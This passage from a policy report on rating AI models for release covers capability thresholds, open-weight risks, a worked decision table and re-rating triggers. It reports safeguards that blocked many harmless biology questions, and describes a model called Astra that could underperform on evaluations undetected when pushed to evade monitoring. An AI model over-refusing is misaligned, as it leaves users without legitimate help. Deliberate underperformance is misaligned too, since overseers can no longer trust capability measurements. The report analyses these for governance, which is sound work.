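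The downside of excluding people is easier to see. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would block many harmless ones. A weaker model answered instead, even when someone only wanted to understand a blood test. In August 2026 Anthropic cut these substitutions by about 85 per cent, but it kept blocking professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

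Trusted-access programmes reduce this burden mainly for established institutions. A small security firm without a recognised credential can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has existed for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Independent researchers cannot get it. OpenAI does not offer its security programme in every region, and its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After a technical error in its process, OpenAI withdrew access from the affected users and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. An exporter refused a licence can at least learn the government's reasons and appeal within the Commerce Department.

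Regional limits exclude many people with harmless aims. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its rules bar all these efforts, because a user's location is much easier to establish than their purpose. People can also try another provider if one turns them away. When Claude refused requests from the service behind the chikungunya application, the service began sending them to a competitor's model.

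## How would a rating of models built on these rules work?

A rating combines several judgements about a model into one decision about how its developer may release it. Several schemes already do this, in quite different ways.

### Four dimensions for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote their framework of November 2026 for open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach those of the best models anywhere. Tse and colleagues assess four dimensions:

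- **Deployment environment.** Where people use the model, under what rules, and who can oversee them.
- **Threat source.** Who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, operators' mistakes and flaws in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability.** What the model can do without additional safeguards.
- **Societal resilience.** How well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies that make DNA to order check what their customers want.

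A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can offset. Tse and colleagues recommend deciding this with one overall judgement rather than a formula or a separate test for each dimension.

Publishing the weights makes the first three dimensions worse. People can run the model without oversight, and it becomes available at once to everyone from ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks to teams with resources like the developer's. The relevant capability is then the most such a team could extract, so Tse and colleagues would set a lower trigger for open-weight models. Suppose the danger line is 60 on a 100-point test and a model scores 45 as released. A hosted model stays below the line if its safeguards hold, but 45 is too high for a downloadable model whose score a skilled team can raise to 70.

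This reasoning works for scores measured at release. Officials who test the adapted version have already allowed for tampering, and would count it twice if they also lowered the line. A small extra margin may still be justified because a release of weights is permanent. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way, because people who had downloaded the weights would still have them.

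Societal resilience is harder to apply to models with published weights. People in every country can download the weights on the day they are released, so good defences in the developer's country do little to protect people elsewhere.

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. Green allows full release, yellow allows only restricted or staged release, and red suspends release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through an API, and finally as published weights.

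### Tucker's criteria

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, edited a book in 2012 that rated emerging technologies in both fields. The Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, a review by Michael Moodie, describes two sets of criteria, which the contributors scored as high, medium or low:

| Risk of misuse | How easy the technology is to govern |
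|---|---|
| How accessible it is | How mature it is |
| How easily people can misuse it | How many scientific disciplines it combines |
| How much harm misuse could do | Whether it is mostly hardware or information |
| How soon misuse could happen | How fast it is advancing |
| | How far it has spread internationally |

Of the 14 technologies, only chemical microprocessing devices (miniature equipment for making chemicals) ranked high on both risk and governability, so Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak made them the top priority. Five others, including the synthesis of viral genomes, had a mix of high and medium rankings and came next.

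That ordering helps an agency decide where its effort will achieve most, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a very dangerous technology that nobody can govern would rank lower. Published model weights would probably rank lower for this reason, since they are pure information and spread worldwide immediately. The same weights are much easier to govern the day before publication.

Tucker considered the evidence about motives too weak to score, so he also presumed that some people would want to misuse each technology. Moodie objected that misuse is not automatic. The insecticide Amiton became a weapon only because people in government and industry worked to convert it. Moodie is right about the history, but Tucker's presumption suits a rating that has to cover every future user of a model.

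### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies mostly use thresholds instead of scores. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* rates a model's capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

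In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, making Astra the first model to do so. Two days later the company released it as a hosted model, initially reserving the most advanced security functions for a small group of testers. Reaching the threshold required stronger safeguards during development and before launch, but did not block the release.

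OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework has three tiers for cyberattacks and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The second tier for biological and chemical threats concerns help for novices, as does the High threshold that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's release cannot raise it, which avoids the "boiling frog" problem. OpenAI also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

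Other developers define their thresholds differently. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a "Critical Capability Level" is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by an identified route if nobody took precautions. The company added lower "tracked" levels in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's account of the change, these levels trigger proportionate assessment and precautions earlier. Anthropic commits to certain minimum protections, including classifiers, once a model reaches its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company makes this commitment regardless of what competitors do, but offers some of its other proposals only as recommendations for the whole industry.

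OpenAI treats a capability as a concern only if it meets five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Because a capability must meet all five rather than reach a total score, extreme severity cannot make up for an implausible scenario.

### An illustrative rating

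The following rating is this report's illustration, and no government or company uses it. It has four inputs: the model's capability after worst-case adaptation, the cost of that adaptation, availability elsewhere, and the control the provider keeps after release.

Experts first set a danger threshold at 60 on a 100-point test. At that score, they expect a model to contribute materially to an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, the figures in OpenAI's governance framework. Evaluators then spend up to $10 million trying to raise the model's score. For a hosted model, they may use only methods available to a customer, such as jailbreaks, outside tools and any fine-tuning the provider allows.

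Here are three invented cases. The first two use a hacking test and the third a test of virus design.

| Model | Highest score reached | Lowest cost of reaching 60 | Best public alternative | Control after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, hosted | 84 | $300,000 | 58 | Anyone can subscribe, provider can withdraw it |
| Same model, open weights | 90 | $40,000 | 58 | None |
| Small biology model, open weights | 66 | $2 million | 52 | None |

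Most of the $300,000 pays for finding a way past the hosted model's safeguards while the provider keeps closing accounts. Attackers who have the weights can remove the refusals and train the model further. The biology model is cheap to run but needs laboratory data that few people have, which explains the $2 million.

### Why adding scores fails

An obvious way to combine the inputs is to give each one 0 to 3 points, with more points for more danger, and add them up:

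| Input | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Below 40 | 40–59 | 60–79 | 80 or more |
| Cost of reaching 60 | Over $5 million, or not reached | $1–5 million | $100,000 to $1 million | Under $100,000 |
| Lead over the best alternative | None | 1–10 | 11–20 | Over 20 |
| Control | Hosted, vetted users | Hosted, open to all | Download for approved users | Download for anyone |

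The totals are:

hosted frontier model = 3 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 9

same model with open weights = 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12

small biology model = 2 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8

If officials restricted every model with at least 9 points, they would restrict the hosted model but let the biology model go online freely, even though it crosses the danger line, is well ahead of anything public, and cannot be recalled. The biology model scores below 9 because adapting it is expensive, so the rating lets a temporary obstacle offset a permanent loss of control. Only one team has to pay for the adaptation. If that team posts its version, everyone else can use it for almost nothing, and the biology model's score rises to 10 when it is too late for officials to restrict it.

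Giving control more weight corrects some rankings but leaves or creates other errors. Doubling its points puts the biology model ahead of the hosted one, by 11 to 10. But another published model that just crosses the danger line, at a cost of $8 million and with a lead of 6 over its nearest rival, would get 9 points (2 + 0 + 1 + 6) and still rank below the hosted model. Tripling the points for control would lift it to 12, against 11 for the hosted model. But a published model that never gets above 50 and leads its rivals by 15 would also get 12 (1 + 0 + 2 + 9), although it is below the danger line.

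Multiplying the points has a different fault, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Any model hosted for vetted users would score zero, however dangerous it was and however weak its safeguards.

### A decision table

With a decision table, officials avoid these trade-offs by considering the inputs in order. They read each row from left to right, and a dash means that the input makes no difference.

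| Highest score | Comparable model already public? | Can the provider withdraw it? | Cost of reaching 60 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 55 | – | – | – | Release in any form |
| 55 or more | Yes | – | – | Release in any form, after notifying officials |
| 55 or more | No | Yes | $1 million or more | General hosted access, with monitoring |
| 55 or more | No | Yes | Under $1 million | Hosted access, with dangerous functions for vetted users only |
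| 55 or more | No | No | – | Do not publish the weights |

The cut-off is 55 instead of 60 because evaluators may have missed a better method of adaptation. A model counts as comparable if it was public on a fixed date and scores within 5 points of the rated model after the same effort to adapt it. Fixing the date stops a series of small gains from going uncounted. The disadvantage is that officials will ignore rivals' later releases until they move the date.

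The hosted frontier model falls in the fourth row. Its provider could give more people access to the dangerous functions once better safeguards raised the attackers' cost above $1 million. The same model with open weights falls in the last row, and so does the biology model, whose high adaptation cost no longer improves its rating. Its developer could still offer it as a hosted model.

An irreversible release is excusable if the model cannot do serious harm even after adaptation, or if people can already download something just as dangerous. Both conditions directly affect how much harm the release would add. A high cost of adaptation does not excuse a release, because that cost may fall.

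Tse and colleagues include downloads for approved users among the options for intermediate risks. The table is stricter about these downloads because a provider cannot withdraw a copy it has handed over, and one leak is enough to make the model public, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

These decisions concern general release. A developer that knew a customer was running a nerve agent programme could still need a licence under a catch-all clause to supply that customer, even for a model in the first row.

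### How reliable would the ratings be?

The numbers look more exact than they are. Moodie wondered whether another group of equally good experts would have scored Tucker's technologies the same way, and two panels could easily disagree about whether the danger line belongs at 60. If the line belonged at 75, with the same 5-point margin, the table would restrict the biology model for no good reason.

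The biology model's score could be 8 points too high, or the hosted model's estimated cost wrong by a factor of three, without changing either decision. Under the points system, however, lowering the estimated cost for the biology model from $2 million to $900,000 would be enough to restrict it. A model that scores 56 on a test with a margin of error of 4 would be hard to classify under either system, and officials would need to test it further.

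The inputs also depend on each other. Publishing the frontier model's weights removes the provider's control and makes adaptation cheaper, so the points system counts one decision twice. The table avoids this by ignoring cost once control is gone, but the inputs are still linked in other ways. For example, a strong public model can make a weaker one cheaper to adapt, because attackers can train the weaker model on the stronger one's answers. Evaluators therefore have to measure every input again for each form of release.

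Tse and colleagues' overall judgement can account for such links more flexibly, but outsiders would find it hard to check, and a developer eager to publish could give resilience whatever weight it needed to justify publishing. With a table, critics can at least point to the number they think is wrong.

A developer whose model scores 57 has a strong incentive to get it down to 54. It might train the model to fail the particular questions in the test, or remove only the knowledge they cover. The model might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, mainly by instructing it to. This is evidence that Astra can underperform undetected, but not that it tends to.

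Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that material from the test had contaminated the result, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently.

Outside evaluators with unpublished questions and full access to the weights would make manipulation harder. They could train the model further on the tested skill, which would often bring back a hidden ability. They should also rate related releases together. Otherwise a developer could publish a model that scores 54 and, a week later, a data set that raises its score to 70.

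### When to rate again

Even an accurate rating can go out of date quickly. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's system card, the document that reports its safety tests, to include results from updated evaluations. A week later, when the model had been out for less than a month, the company added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Companies also revise the thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August.

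Tse and colleagues would have developers test again after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. OpenAI lists further training, riskier uses and serious incidents as possible reasons to update its reports to EU regulators. For the illustrative rating, these events should force a new assessment:

- The developer trains the model further or changes its design.
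- Someone connects it to tools that substantially extend what it can do, or the developer builds an agent on it.
- The developer plans to change the form of release, above all to publish the weights.
- A thief copies the weights of a hosted model, which ends the provider's control.
- Researchers or attackers find a much cheaper way to adapt the model or get past its safeguards.
- Somebody publishes an adapted version, or data that was previously hard to get.
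- A comparable model becomes public, which may justify relaxing a restriction.
- The model plays a part in a serious incident.

Officials should also set a time limit, because costs can fall gradually without any one event to prompt a review. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, unless it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The exception is reasonable for a hosted model that the company can retire, but an open-weight model stays in use after its successor arrives.

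If a new rating moves a published model into the last row of the table, officials can no longer carry out the decision. Hosting sites can still remove copies, software companies can release fixes quickly, and DNA suppliers can tighten their checks. The developer can also hold back the next version, which may be the only one it still controls.
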